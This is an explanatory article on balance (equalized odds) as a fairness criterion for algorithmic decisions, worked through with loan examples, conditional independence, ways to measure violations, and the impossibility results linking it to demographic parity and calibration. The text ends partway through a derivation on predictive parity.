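# Balance as a fairness criterion for algorithmic decisions: decisions independent of a protected attribute given the outcome

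## Decisions, outcomes and protected groups: what balance asks

Balance is a fairness criterion for decisions based on predictions about people, such as whether a bank grants a loan, a judge releases a defendant or a hospital treats a patient. A decision rule is balanced if, among people with the same true outcome, the chance of each decision is the same in every protected group. For a bank, this means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their race or sex, and that the same holds among people who would not repay. Computer scientists more often call the criterion equalized odds or separation, and *Comparative Separation* (2026) describes it as particularly influential among criteria that compare groups. It is one of several statistical fairness criteria, some of which conflict, and scholars disagree about whether a fair decision must satisfy it.

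### A loan decision and its parts

A bank has to approve or refuse a loan application before it knows whether the applicant would repay. We write a for the decision and y for the outcome, which here is whether the applicant would repay. The bank does know the applicant's features x, such as income, debts and years of credit history. A decision rule gives the probability π(a|x) of taking decision a for a person with features x. This probability is usually 0 or 1, but a rule may also decide at random among people with the same features, and some balanced rules need to.

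The protected attribute, z, is the group membership on which the decision should not unfairly depend. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids creditors to discriminate by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan 2023, chapter *Classification*). The attribute may be among the features the bank sees, or the bank may never record it, but testing the decision rule for balance requires it in either case.

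Lenders often reduce an applicant's features to a risk score, a single number that tracks how likely the outcome is, and then approve everyone above a cut-off. US lenders use FICO credit scores, which run from 300 to 850, in this way. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gave 620 as the common cut-off for a prime-rate loan. Other scores are meant as probabilities, so a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of repayment.

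Two of these terms, "positive" and "outcome", cause trouble in practice. In the loan example, repayment is the positive outcome and approval is the positive decision, so a false positive is a loan to someone who defaults. In research on criminal risk, the positive outcome is usually a new offence and the positive decision is a high-risk label, so a false positive is a high-risk label for someone who does not reoffend, which harms that person. Barocas and colleagues call this inversion a frequent source of confusion. The outcome depends on how repayment is defined. In the credit data that Hardt, Price and Srebro used, a person counted as in default after failing to pay a debt for at least 90 days on any one account within the following 18 to 24 months. A bank also does not find out whether the people it refused would have repaid, but the example below assumes that this is known.

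### Two hundred applicants

Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. In the first group 60 would repay, and in the second 30 would. The bank cannot tell exactly who would repay, but it has enough information about the applicants that its rule approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in both groups.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
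| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Would repay, and the bank approves | 48 | 24 |
| Would not repay | 40 | 70 |
| Would not repay, but the bank approves | 8 | 14 |
| All approvals | 56 | 38 |

A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the positive outcome, which is 60% in the first group and 30% in the second. The true positive rate is the share of people with the positive outcome who receive the positive decision, here 48 of 60 and 24 of 30, or 80% in both groups. The false positive rate is the share of people with the negative outcome who receive the positive decision, here 8 of 40 and 14 of 70, or 20% in both. Since both rates match, the rule is balanced. If only the true positive rates matched, the rule would satisfy a weaker condition that Hardt, Price and Srebro named equal opportunity. That condition requires equal rates of positive decisions only among people who would repay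 the bank.

The same rule fails several other common tests. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, and the bank approves 56% of the first group but only 38% of the second. It is debatable whether this counts against the rule. A bank with perfect foresight would approve exactly the 60 applicants in the first group and the 30 in the second who repay. It would miss demographic parity by even more, though its true positive rate would be 100% and its false positive rate zero in both groups. Perfect prediction always satisfies balance, but so does giving everyone the same chance whatever their features, for example by tossing a coin for each applicant, so balance does not measure how good the decisions are.

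Predictive parity requires that the share of approved applicants who repay be the same in every group. Here 48 of 56 repay in the first group (85.7%) and 24 of 38 in the second (63.2%). The bank approves a fifth of the would-be defaulters in each group, but the second group has 70 of them and the first has 40. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that differing base rates produce such a mismatch when error rates are equal.

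Calibration within groups applies the same idea to scores by requiring that, among people with score s in any group, a fraction s have the positive outcome. Suppose the bank reports only two scores, one for everyone it approves and one for everyone it refuses. Of the 94 people it approves, 72 repay, so it gives them all a score of 0.766. That score matches the repayment rate of the whole pool, but it is too low for the first group, where 85.7% repay, and too high for the second, where 63.2% do. Chouldechova uses "calibration" slightly more loosely, to mean that people with equal scores repay at equal rates across groups, whether or not that rate equals the score. She also warns that a score can meet this condition at every value and still violate predictive parity once a lender applies a cut-off, because the people above the cut-off may cluster just over it in one group and far above it in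 the other.

### Independence once the outcome is known

Two facts about a person are independent if learning one doesn't help you guess the other. In the example, the decision and the group are not independent. An applicant picked at random from the 200 has a 50% chance of belonging to the first group. If we learn that the bank approved the application, the chance rises to 56 in 94, or about 60%.

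Now suppose you already know that the applicant would repay. Two thirds of the people who would repay belong to the first group (60 of 90), as do two thirds of those among them whom the bank approves (48 of 72). Learning that the applicant was approved therefore does not change the probability that they belong to the first group. The same is true among the people who would not repay, where the first group makes up 36.4% of both applicants (40 of 110) and approvals (8 of 22). This is called conditional independence. The decision and the group are related only because both are related to the outcome, so they are unrelated among people with the same outcome.

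Dimitrakakis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Fairness*, write the condition as

P(a, z | y) = P(a | y) P(z | y)

for every decision a, group z and outcome y. Read aloud: among people with outcome y, the chance that a person both receives decision a and belongs to group z equals the chance of receiving a times the chance of belonging to z. For approvals, the first group and repayment, the left side is 48 out of 90, or 53.3%, and the right side is 80% times 66.7%, which comes to the same. Dividing both sides by P(z | y) gives the more familiar form, P(a | y, z) = P(a | y), or in words, that knowing the group does not change the chance of the decision for someone whose outcome is y. With two outcomes and two decisions this is just the equality of true and false positive rates. The general form also covers cases with more of either, such as a bank that can approve, refuse or offer a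 smaller loan.

Balance lets decisions vary with the group only through the outcome. It allows the gap between 56 and 38 approvals because the gap comes entirely from the different numbers of people who would repay. Barocas and colleagues explain its appeal by treating the outcome as a rough measure of merit. On this view, people with the same outcome have an equal claim to acceptance, so their group should make no difference.

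### Balance is not the same as ignoring the attribute

Withholding the protected attribute from a rule, a more obvious approach to fairness, does not guarantee balance. Hardt, Price and Srebro call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and consider it ineffective because other features often reveal the attribute. For example, a browsing history can reveal a person's sex through many small correlations, none of which would be enough alone. Even when the data don't reveal anyone's group, the rule can be unbalanced.

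A bank might see only one feature of the same 200 applicants, whether they have a long credit history. In the first group, 48 of the 60 applicants who would repay have one, as do 16 of the 40 who would not. In the second group, whose members have had less access to credit, 12 of the 30 who would repay have one, as do 14 of the 70 who would not. If the bank approves only applicants with a long history, without knowing anyone's group, its true positive rate is 80% in the first group and 40% in the second, and its false positive rate is 40% in the first and 20% in the second. A creditworthy applicant from the second group is half as likely to get a loan as one from the first.

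A rule that takes group membership into account can fix this. Suppose the bank approves everyone in the second group with a long history and tosses a coin for each such applicant in the first. In the first group, it now approves on average 24 of the 60 who would repay and 8 of the 40 who would not. The approval rates are then 40% and 20% in both groups, so the rule is balanced. But the bank refuses 24 more people who would have repaid, without approving anyone new in the second group, which helps explain why critics object to what balance can require.

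Real credit scores show the same pattern. Hardt and colleagues used a sample of 301,536 scores from 2003 to model a lender that needed 82% of its borrowers not to default. With one cut-off for everybody, black applicants who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. To equalize both error rates, the lender had to set two cut-offs for each race. Applicants above the upper cut-off were guaranteed a loan, and those between the two entered a lottery.

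The problem can also arise when neither group is a worse risk. In *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt simulate two groups who are equally likely to repay but whose scores are spread differently. When the bank picks the most profitable shared cut-off, people who would repay get fewer loans in one group than in the other.

Removing more information about group membership from a model can widen the gap in error rates between groups. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, trained models that never take the group as an input, and then also removed traces of it from the models' internal summary of each person. The gap grew from 0.28 to 0.40 on Adult, a standard set of census records for predicting income, and from 0.05 to 0.31 on Dutch, another benchmark. If the summaries look alike in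 two groups with different base rates, the model selects both groups at the same rate, so its errors must fall unevenly. Removing the traces only among people with the same outcome, as balance requires, cut the gaps to 0.08 and 0.03. This did not always help, though, and on a third dataset, about crime in American communities, the gap rose from 0.20 to 0.28.

### Where the word comes from, and where people part

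The term "balance" comes from Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), who used it for scores rather than decisions in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They required people with the positive outcome to have the same average score in each group ("balance for the positive class"), and likewise for people with the negative outcome. This is weaker than full independence given the outcome. Suppose every borrower who repays in one group scores 0.6, while in the other group half of those who repay score 0.3 and half score 0.9. The averages are equal, but a cut-off of 0.5 accepts all the repayers in the first group and only half in the second. Dimitrakakis and colleagues later applied the term to decision rules, where it means full independence, as it does here.

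The idea dates from the 1970s. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, American researchers began to ask how to tell whether an admissions or employment test was fair, and Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, found most of the modern criteria in that work. In 1973, Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates and Robert Linn described predictive parity. In 1976, Petersen and Novick considered balance, which requires both equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates. By the end of the decade the work had largely stopped, with no agreement on which criterion to prefer. Interest revived in 2016 with a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk that criminal defendants will reoffend. Its errors fell unequally on black and white defendants, although it does not base its predictions on race, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*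 notes.

People who accept every figure in the loan table can still disagree about what it means. Someone who would repay has an 80% chance of a loan in either group, and defenders of equal error rates think fairness requires this. But among approved applicants, 85.7% of one group will repay and 63.2% of the other, and philosophers such as Brian Hedden hold that fairness requires a score to carry the same evidential weight for everyone. Some people think the two demands can be reconciled, and others distrust the recorded outcomes. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) points out that a criterion based on recorded outcomes can perpetuate any bias in them, so the second group's 30% repayment rate may be unreliable. People who want balance have to decide how much accuracy or profit they would give up for it, and whether a bank may randomize decisions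 for applicants of one race but not another. They also have to decide what balance can mean for a real bank, which has no such table and can only estimate the probabilities in it.

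## Writing balance for decision rules that use probabilities

A bank that sometimes decides by lottery doesn't have a fixed decision for each applicant, so balance has to be a condition on the probabilities its rule assigns to decisions. Dimitrakakis and colleagues define balance this way, as P(a, z | y) = P(a | y) P(z | y). These probabilities depend partly on the population, which determines how features, outcomes and groups are related, and partly on the rule. The bank controls only the rule, and a little algebra separates the rule's contribution from the population's.

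### A condition the bank can check

The bank decides on x alone. (If it looks at an applicant's group, then the group is one of the features.) Among people with features x, the chance of decision a is therefore π(a|x), whatever their outcome or group. Adding up over all the feature values gives

P(a, z | y) = Σₓ π(a|x) P(x, z | y)

P(a | y) = Σₓ π(a|x) P(x | y)

Putting both into the definition and collecting terms leaves

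Σₓ π(a|x) [P(x, z | y) − P(x | y) P(z | y)] = 0

for every a, y and z. Dimitrakakis and colleagues write the bracket as Δ(x, y, z). Among people with outcome y, it compares how often features x and group z occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. It is positive where the group has more than its share of people with those features, and negative where it has less. The bank cannot change any of these numbers. It can only choose chances of approval that make the surpluses and shortfalls cancel.

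The trivial rule always satisfies this condition. If everyone has the same chance p of approval, p factors out of the sum, and the remaining bracketed terms add up to P(z | y) − P(z | y), which is zero. This holds for any population, so the bank can follow the trivial rule without knowing anything about its applicants.

Because the condition is linear in π, mixing balanced rules gives another balanced rule. For example, if a bank tosses a coin for each applicant to choose between two balanced rules, the combined rule is also balanced. However, the condition applies to the probabilities of decisions, so the actual decisions for a few dozen applicants in a particular month can still be uneven across groups.

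### When other rules can satisfy it

For a yes-or-no decision, we only need to check approvals, since the condition for refusals follows from them. The bank then chooses one number for each feature value, the probability of approval. Balance gives one equation for each pair of outcome and group, requiring the group's approval rate to equal the overall rate for that outcome. The overall rate is a weighted average of the group rates, so if all groups but one match it, the last must match too. That leaves |Y|(|Z| − 1) equations, where |Y| is the number of outcomes and |Z| the number of groups. With two outcomes and two groups, there are two equations, one for the true positive rates and one for the false positive rates.

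Giving everyone the same chance solves the equations and uses up one degree of freedom. To be sure that another solution exists, the bank needs at least two more feature values than equations, which here means four. It can then start with a chance of 1/2 for everyone and add a multiple of the other solution small enough to keep every chance between 0 and 1. The proof by Dimitrakakis and colleagues requires more feature values than pairs of outcome and group. Here that means at least five, which is sufficient but more than necessary.

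When the bank saw only whether applicants had a long credit history, it had two feature values and two equations, and the only balanced rule for its applicants was the trivial one, which gives everyone the same chance of approval. Once the bank also looks at the group, it has four feature values. One balanced rule then approves everyone with a long history in the second group and half of those with a long history in the first. Every other balanced rule combines this one with an equal chance for everyone. Without lotteries, the bank would have to approve everyone or no one to stay balanced.

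Real data usually leave more room for non-trivial balanced rules. In their experiment on the COMPAS data about reoffending, Dimitrakakis and colleagues had 141 combinations of features and 12 groups defined by sex and race. With two outcomes, balance imposes 22 equations on 141 unknowns, so non-trivial balanced rules must exist, although this does not guarantee that any of them makes good decisions.

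### Four credit bands

Suppose the bank sorts applicants into four bands by their credit record. The table gives the share of each kind of applicant that falls in each band.

| | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group, would repay | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| First group, would not repay | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Second group, would repay | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
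| Second group, would not repay | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

If the bank approves bands 1 and 2, the true positive rate is 80% and the false positive rate is 20% in both groups, so the rule is balanced. If it approves only band 1, the false positive rate is 10% in both groups, but the true positive rate is 40% in one group and 50% in the other, so the rule is not balanced.

The linear condition gives the same answer. With 100 applicants in each group, 60 in the first and 30 in the second would repay. For repayers in the first group, Δ is −0.022 in band 1, +0.022 in band 2 and zero in the other two. Approving both bands brings the sum to zero, while approving band 1 alone leaves −0.022. Among people who would not repay, only the brackets for bands 3 and 4 are nonzero, and they are again equal and opposite. A rule is therefore balanced exactly when it gives bands 1 and 2 the same chance of approval,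 and bands 3 and 4 the same chance, which leaves the bank two probabilities to choose.

This restricts a bank that can't afford to approve everyone in the top two bands. Band 1 has 50 applicants, of whom 78% would repay, and band 2 has 44, of whom 75% would. If the bank has money for 50 loans, it would prefer to lend to everyone in band 1, and 39 of those loans would be repaid. To stay balanced, it could instead choose 50 of the 94 applicants by lottery and expect about 38 to repay. The loss is small here because the two bands are nearly equal risks.

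### Average scores and cut-offs

In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a procedure sorts people into bins according to their features, sometimes splitting people with identical features at random, and everyone in bin b receives the score v_b. If we treat the bin as the decision, this procedure is a rule π(b|x) of the same kind as before. Full balance requires that, for each outcome, every group has the same share of its members in every bin. Kleinberg and colleagues require only average-score balance, which means that, for each outcome y, Σ_b v_b P(b | y, z) is the same for every group z. The two conditions are equivalent when there are two bins with different scores, because the average then determines the shares, but with three or more bins, groups with different shares can have the same average.

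In the earlier example, repayers all score 0.6 in one group and split evenly between 0.3 and 0.9 in the other, so a cut-off of 0.5 favors the first group. If the lender raises the cut-off to 0.7, the true positive rates become 0% and 50%, and the second group does better. Which group the lender's decisions favor can therefore depend on the cut-off, even when repayers in both groups have the same average score.

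Comparing averages may still be right when the score directly determines how people are treated. If a bank lowers its interest rate in proportion to the score, equal average scores among repayers mean that repayers in both groups pay the same rate on average. The rest of the distribution matters when someone uses the score to make a yes-or-no decision.

Chouldechova's error rate balance requires groups to have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates at a single cut-off. Whether a score meets this condition can depend on the cut-off, which was one of the complaints in the dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica had used a cut-off of 4 on a ten-point scale, and some critics thought 7 was more suitable. Chouldechova checked the whole range of cut-offs using data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that the error rates differed between black and white defendants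 at 7 as well.

Hardt and colleagues observe that if a score is independent of the group given the outcome, any cut-off on it yields a balanced decision, as does any other rule that uses only the score. This is because people with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores in every group, so the same share of them scores above any cut-off. Conversely, if every cut-off yields a balanced decision, the score is independent of the group given the outcome, because the shares above all possible cut-offs determine the whole distribution.

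Checking only the final decisions can hide a difference in the scores. If all repayers score 0.6 in one group and 0.9 in the other, a cut-off of 0.5 approves them all. The difference matters again if the lender raises the cut-off above 0.6 or shows the scores to a loan officer. Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, found such a hidden difference on CelebA, a collection of about 203,000 face photographs. Several training methods seemed to have removed most of the dependence on the protected attribute when Xu looked at yes-or-no predictions, but much of it remained in the predicted probabilities.

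### One idea under many names

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of the field's "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation". Balance is a good example, since it is also called equalized odds and separation. The notes for *CS 294*, a course on fairness in machine learning, add "positive rate parity" for the yes-or-no case and call its two halves true positive parity and false positive parity.

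*Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2016) uses "disparate mistreatment" for any difference between groups in misclassification rates, so the term covers more than violations of balance. The paper lists five such rates: the overall error rate, the false positive and false negative rates, and the shares of positive and of negative decisions that are wrong. A rule with no disparate mistreatment in the false positive and false negative rates is balanced. A rule whose positive decisions are wrong equally often in each group has predictive parity instead. In one of the paper's examples, police stops turn up weapons at different rates for different races, which violates predictive parity. A rule can also have equal overall error rates without being balanced. If half of each group would repay a loan, a bank can be right about 80% of both groups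 while all its mistakes in one group are refusals of people who would repay and all its mistakes in the other are loans to people who default.

The weaker forms keep only some of the equations. Equal opportunity keeps those for people with the positive outcome. If the bank approves bands 1, 2 and 3, it meets equal opportunity, with true positive rates of 90% in both groups, but its false positive rates are 60% and 70%. Approving band 1 alone equalizes only the false positive rates, a condition often called predictive equality.

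Which half of balance matters more depends on who bears the harm. Zafar and colleagues suggest that a court assessing defendants before trial might need only equal false positive rates, on the principle that jailing an innocent person is worse than releasing a guilty one. For loans they suggest equal false negative rates, so that deserving applicants in one group are not refused more often than those in another. This is the same as equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates, because the false negative rate is 100% minus the true positive rate.

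Even the name "equal opportunity" does not always refer to the same equation. Hardt and colleagues used it for the equation for people with the positive outcome, but *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2026) uses it, perhaps by mistake, for the equation for people with the negative outcome.

| Name | Where it appears | What must match across groups |
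|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | Hardt and colleagues | All decisions or scores, given the outcome |
| Separation | Xu | The same |
| Positive rate parity | *CS 294* | True and false positive rates |
| Error rate balance | Chouldechova | False positive and false negative rates at one cut-off |
| No disparate mistreatment | Zafar and colleagues | Whichever of five error rates the user picks |
| Balance for the positive and negative class | Kleinberg and colleagues | Average scores, given the outcome |
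| Equal opportunity, or true positive parity | Hardt and colleagues, *CS 294* | True positive rates only |
| Predictive equality, or false positive parity | *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, *CS 294* | False positive rates only |

### More than two outcomes or groups

The same definition applies when there are more than two possible decisions, as when a bank can approve, refuse or offer a smaller loan, and when there are more than two groups. For each group, consider a table with a row for each outcome and a column for each decision, where each cell gives the share of group members with that outcome who receive that decision. Balance requires these tables to be identical across groups. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) uses a similar table for each group, known as a confusion matrix, but its cells give shares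 of the whole group, so one must divide each row by the group's rate of that outcome before comparing the tables.

The weaker forms are harder to extend to three outcomes, because there is no single positive outcome. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* proposes two replacements for cases where the decision is a prediction of the outcome. Diagonal equality requires that, for each outcome, the share of correct predictions is the same in every group. It doesn't restrict which errors make up the rest. Suppose the bank gives a full loan to 70% of the people in each group who would repay one in full. If it offers the other 30% a smaller loan in one group and refuses them in the other, diagonal equality holds for these people, but balance fails. Off-diagonal equality requires every kind of error to be equally common in every group. Since each row adds up to 100%,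 the shares of correct predictions must then match too, so off-diagonal equality, if it holds exactly, is equivalent to balance. Earlier papers had published versions of diagonal equality as "equal opportunity" and "overall accuracy", and one of them also presented it as an extension of equalized odds, which is a stronger condition.

A common shortcut is to pick one outcome, merge the rest and apply the yes-or-no test. Merging can hide a gap between groups because it counts all errors within the merged category as correct. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics* compared the largest gap between groups in any cell of the full table with the largest gap after merging. On a version of the Adult census data with three classes of income and education, the largest gap between men and women was 0.334. Testing one class against the rest gave 0.091, 0.334 or 0.178, depending on the class, so testing only the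 first would have revealed about a quarter of the full gap. On data about whether students drop out, stay enrolled or graduate, with groups defined by gender and international status, the full gap was 0.614, but the largest gap in the three merged tests was 0.446.

Separate checks on race and on sex can also miss differences between combinations of the two. Suppose the people who would repay fall into four equally large groups, and the bank approves 60% of white men and Black women but 80% of white women and Black men. The approval rate is then 70% for each race and each sex. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics* proposes treating every combination of attributes as a separate group. The number of groups then grows quickly, and many contain too few people to estimate their approval rates well.

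### Measuring how far a rule is from balance

Real decision rules are almost never exactly balanced, so auditors need to measure how large the violation is, and they usually accept one below some tolerance.

The most direct measure is the gap in rates. Fairlearn, a software toolkit, takes the difference between the highest and lowest true positive rates across groups, does the same for false positive rates, and reports either the larger difference or the mean of the two. For the bank that approved everyone with a long credit history, the true and false positive rates were 80% and 40% in the first group and 40% and 20% in the second. The gaps are 0.40 and 0.20, so the toolkit would report 0.40 or 0.30. The larger figure does not show which type of error produced it or which group it hurts, and the mean understates a large gap when the other gap is small. Differences also treat false positive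 rates of 1% and 3% the same as rates of 50% and 52%, although in the first pair one group's rate is three times the other's.

Some formulas let gaps of opposite sign cancel. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues describe their measure as an average of absolute gaps, but their formula adds the signed gaps in the false positive and false negative rates before taking the absolute value. For the same bank, it gives 0.10. If the true and false positive rates were 80% and 40% for the first group and 60% and 20% for the second, it would give zero, even though the first group would be more likely to get loans both among people who would repay and among those who wouldn't. In a code review on GitHub, a developer was "very surprised" that another toolkit, AIF360, allowed such canceling, since the purpose of looking at two rates is to consider them separately.

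Dimitrakakis and colleagues instead measure how far each equation is from zero. They raise the size of each deviation to a power p and add up the results over all decisions, outcomes and groups:

Σ_{a,y,z} | Σₓ π(a|x) Δ(x, y, z) |^p

This is the p-th power of the p-norm of the deviations. (They also average it over the models of the world that the decision maker thinks possible.) A larger p gives more weight to the worst deviations. With p = 1, the rule that approves only band 1 scores 0.089, the sum of four deviations of about 0.022 each.

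Group size affects this measure. With two groups, each deviation is the gap in rates multiplied by both groups' shares of the people with that outcome. For band 1 that is 0.1 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 0.022. If a minority makes up 1% of the people who would repay, and the bank approves 40% of them but 80% of the others, the gap is four times as large, yet the deviation is only 0.004. This weighting makes sense if the aim is to limit the total amount of unequal treatment in a population, but it gives small minorities little protection.

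Conditional mutual information has the same weakness. It measures how much the decision reveals about a person's group once the outcome is known:

I(a; z | y) = Σ_y P(y) Σ_{a,z} P(a, z | y) log [ P(a, z | y) / (P(a | y) P(z | y)) ]

Balance makes every fraction inside the logarithm equal to 1, so the sum is zero, and it is zero only under balance. Xu also uses the sum as a penalty in training, and favors it because one formula covers any number of outcomes and groups. The sum also limits what any auditor could find. Suppose an auditor turns decisions and groups into numbers in any way, as long as both sets of numbers average zero within each outcome and lie between −1 and 1. Xu proves that the size of their covariance among people with the same outcome, averaged over outcomes, is at most √(2I).

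The number is hard to interpret. Among people who would repay, it is 0.0045 (using natural logarithms) for the 10-point gap from approving only band 1, and 0.0038 for the 40-point gap against the 1% minority. By this measure, the second case is closer to balance, even though the bank halves the minority's chances of approval.

Small samples also distort it. Xu shows that the estimate from a finite sample is too high on average, by about the number of separate equations divided by twice the sample size. With two outcomes, two decisions and two groups, that is 2/400, or 0.005, for 200 applicants. The true value for the rule that approves only band 1, counting everyone, is 0.002, less than half the expected error. Xu's largest test, which predicts 20 occupations across nine racial groups, has 3,040 equations, but the main version of its dataset has only 2,576 people. The formula gives an excess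 of about 0.59, though it is only a rough guide with so few people. An auditor who found a value of that size could not conclude from it that the rule was unbalanced.

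## Why balance conflicts with equal selection rates and with calibration

The bank's rule in the first example is balanced, yet it approves a larger share of the first group than of the second, and approved applicants from the first group repay more often. As long as the two groups repay at different rates, no useful balanced rule can approve them at equal rates, and very few can make approved applicants from both groups repay equally often. The proofs take a few lines of algebra, and Kleinberg and colleagues stress that theirs applies to human decision makers as well as to algorithms. All of these proofs assume that each group's base rate is fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) relaxes this assumption by letting people change their behavior in response to the rule.

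### Equal selection rates

Write p for a group's base rate, and TPR and FPR for its true and false positive rates. The people a bank approves either would repay or would not, so

selection rate = p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR = FPR + p·(TPR − FPR)

Under a balanced rule, both groups have the same TPR and FPR, so their selection rates differ by the difference in base rates times (TPR − FPR). The bank, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%, approves 56% of one group and 38% of the other, a gap of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, someone who would default has the same chance of a loan as someone who would repay, so the decisions carry no information about repayment.

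A balanced rule can have a small selection gap, but then it must be a weak rule. If the bank wants a gap of at most 5 points, its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most 0.05/0.3, or about 17 points. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, turn this into a limit on accuracy. If a share r of all applicants would repay, a balanced rule is wrong about at least

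min(r, 1 − r) × (1 − selection gap / base-rate gap)

of them. Here r is 45%, so with a 5-point gap the bank would be wrong about at least 37.5% of applicants. At present it is wrong about 20%, and if it refused everyone it would be wrong about 45%.

A bank can also give up some balance to bring the selection rates closer together. Matsui Smola and Smola show that the selection gap plus the larger of the two error-rate gaps is always at least the base-rate gap times (TPR − FPR), with TPR and FPR measured in either group. If the bank keeps 60 points between its true and false positive rates, the sum must therefore be at least 18 points. Currently, the selection gap accounts for all 18.

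Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, show the conflict on a graph of true positive rate against false positive rate. If a bank uses the same selection rate q for every group, each group's two rates must lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the group's base rate. For groups with different base rates, the lines cross only where both rates equal q, which means the bank selects at random.

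In their example, a bank preselects mortgage applications. A third of 6,000 experienced workers would repay on time, but only a tenth of 2,000 young workers would. If the bank has a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups, it preselects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones. If it instead selects 30% of each group and keeps the 70% true positive rate, its false positive rate is 10% for experienced workers and 26% for young ones.

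This matters for audits in the Netherlands, where the human rights institute's framework for assessing risk profiling compares a group's share of the people selected with its share of the population. That comparison is equivalent to demographic parity. Auditors like it because they do not need to know anyone's true outcome, but a profile can pass with very unequal error rates or fail despite being balanced. Bargh and colleagues, who work at the Dutch justice ministry's research center, therefore want auditors to look for differences in base rates before they interpret the result. This is sensible, though estimating base rates requires some of the outcome data that demographic parity lets auditors do without.

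### Calibrated scores

The best-known conflict is between calibration within groups and average-score balance. The proof by Kleinberg and colleagues begins with the people in one group who share a score s. Calibration means that a fraction s of them have the positive outcome, so their scores add up to the number of positive outcomes among them. Adding over all scores shows that the group's average score equals its base rate p.

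Under average-score balance, both groups also share the same average score s₁ among people with the positive outcome and s₀ among the rest. The average over a whole group is then p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀, so each group must satisfy

p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀ = p

Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

(p₁ − p₂)(s₁ − s₀) = p₁ − p₂

If the base rates differ, s₁ − s₀ must be 1. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, this means everyone with the positive outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

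In the loan example, the first group has 30 more repayers per 100 applicants than the second, so calibration requires its average score to be 0.3 higher. Under balance, if repayers score 0.5 more than defaulters on average in both groups, the 30 extra repayers raise the first group's average by only 0.15. The two differences are equal only when the score separates repayers from defaulters completely.

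Suppose the bank's applicants are given calibrated scores. In the first group, approved applicants would score 0.857 and refused ones 0.273, since 12 of the 44 people refused would have repaid. In the second group, the scores would be 0.632 and 0.097. The scores would then be unbalanced even though the approvals are still balanced, because people who would repay would average 0.74 in the first group and 0.52 in the second, and people who would not repay would average 0.39 and 0.20.

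The conflict disappears only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The theorem applies whether or not a procedure uses group membership, and it assumes that the procedure has the true probability of the outcome for every set of features. More data therefore cannot remove the conflict unless they make prediction perfect.

Equal base rates guarantee only that one score meets all the conditions. That score gives everyone the base rate, so it cannot tell people apart. The most accurate score may still violate balance. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a more informative score meeting all the conditions exists exactly when one informative calibrated score gives repayers in the first group an average at least as high as repayers in the second, and another gives repayers in the second group an average at least as high as those in the first. Mixing the two in the right proportions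 then equalizes the averages. If people with the same features must get the same score, deciding whether such a score exists is NP-complete, meaning that it belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient general method.

Weakening calibration does not help much either, because the proof uses it only to fix each group's average score. Matsui Smola and Smola point out that the same argument covers a 2024 theorem of Stewart and colleagues, in which the average score may differ from the base rate as long as the difference is the same in both groups. That difference cancels in the subtraction, so the score must again be perfect.

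### When the conditions hold only approximately

Real scores never meet such conditions exactly, so it matters whether small violations are enough to escape the theorem. Kleinberg and colleagues allow each equality to fail by a relative error of ε. They prove that the base rates must then be within f(ε) of each other, or else people with the positive outcome must score at least 1 − f(ε) on average in each group, where

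f(ε) = √ε · max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

With an error of 1%, f is about 0.105. If two groups' base rates are 30 points apart, the score must then average at least 0.895 among people with the positive outcome. With an error of 5%, f is about 0.32, and the theorem no longer rules out anything for these groups.

Matsui Smola and Smola give a sharper version for exactly calibrated scores. In each group, the base-rate gap times the average distance between score and outcome is at most a weighted average of the two gaps in average scores. If both gaps are at most 0.05 and the base-rate gap is 0.3, the scores can be off by at most 0.05/0.3, or about 0.17, on average. The bank's calibrated scores are off by 0.31 in the first group and 0.29 in the second, so the bank would need much better predictions to bring the averages that close.

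### Predictive parity

Many decision makers never see a calibrated score and care only whether approved applicants repay. The share who do, which predictive parity equalizes, is called the positive predictive value, or PPV. In a group with base rate p,

PPV = p·TPR / [p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR]

The number of bad approvals for every good one, (1 − PPV)/PPV, is therefore (1 − p)·FPR divided by p·TPR. Solving for the false positive rate gives the identity that Chouldechova used:

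FPR = [p/(1 − p)] · [(1 − PPV)/PPV] · TPR

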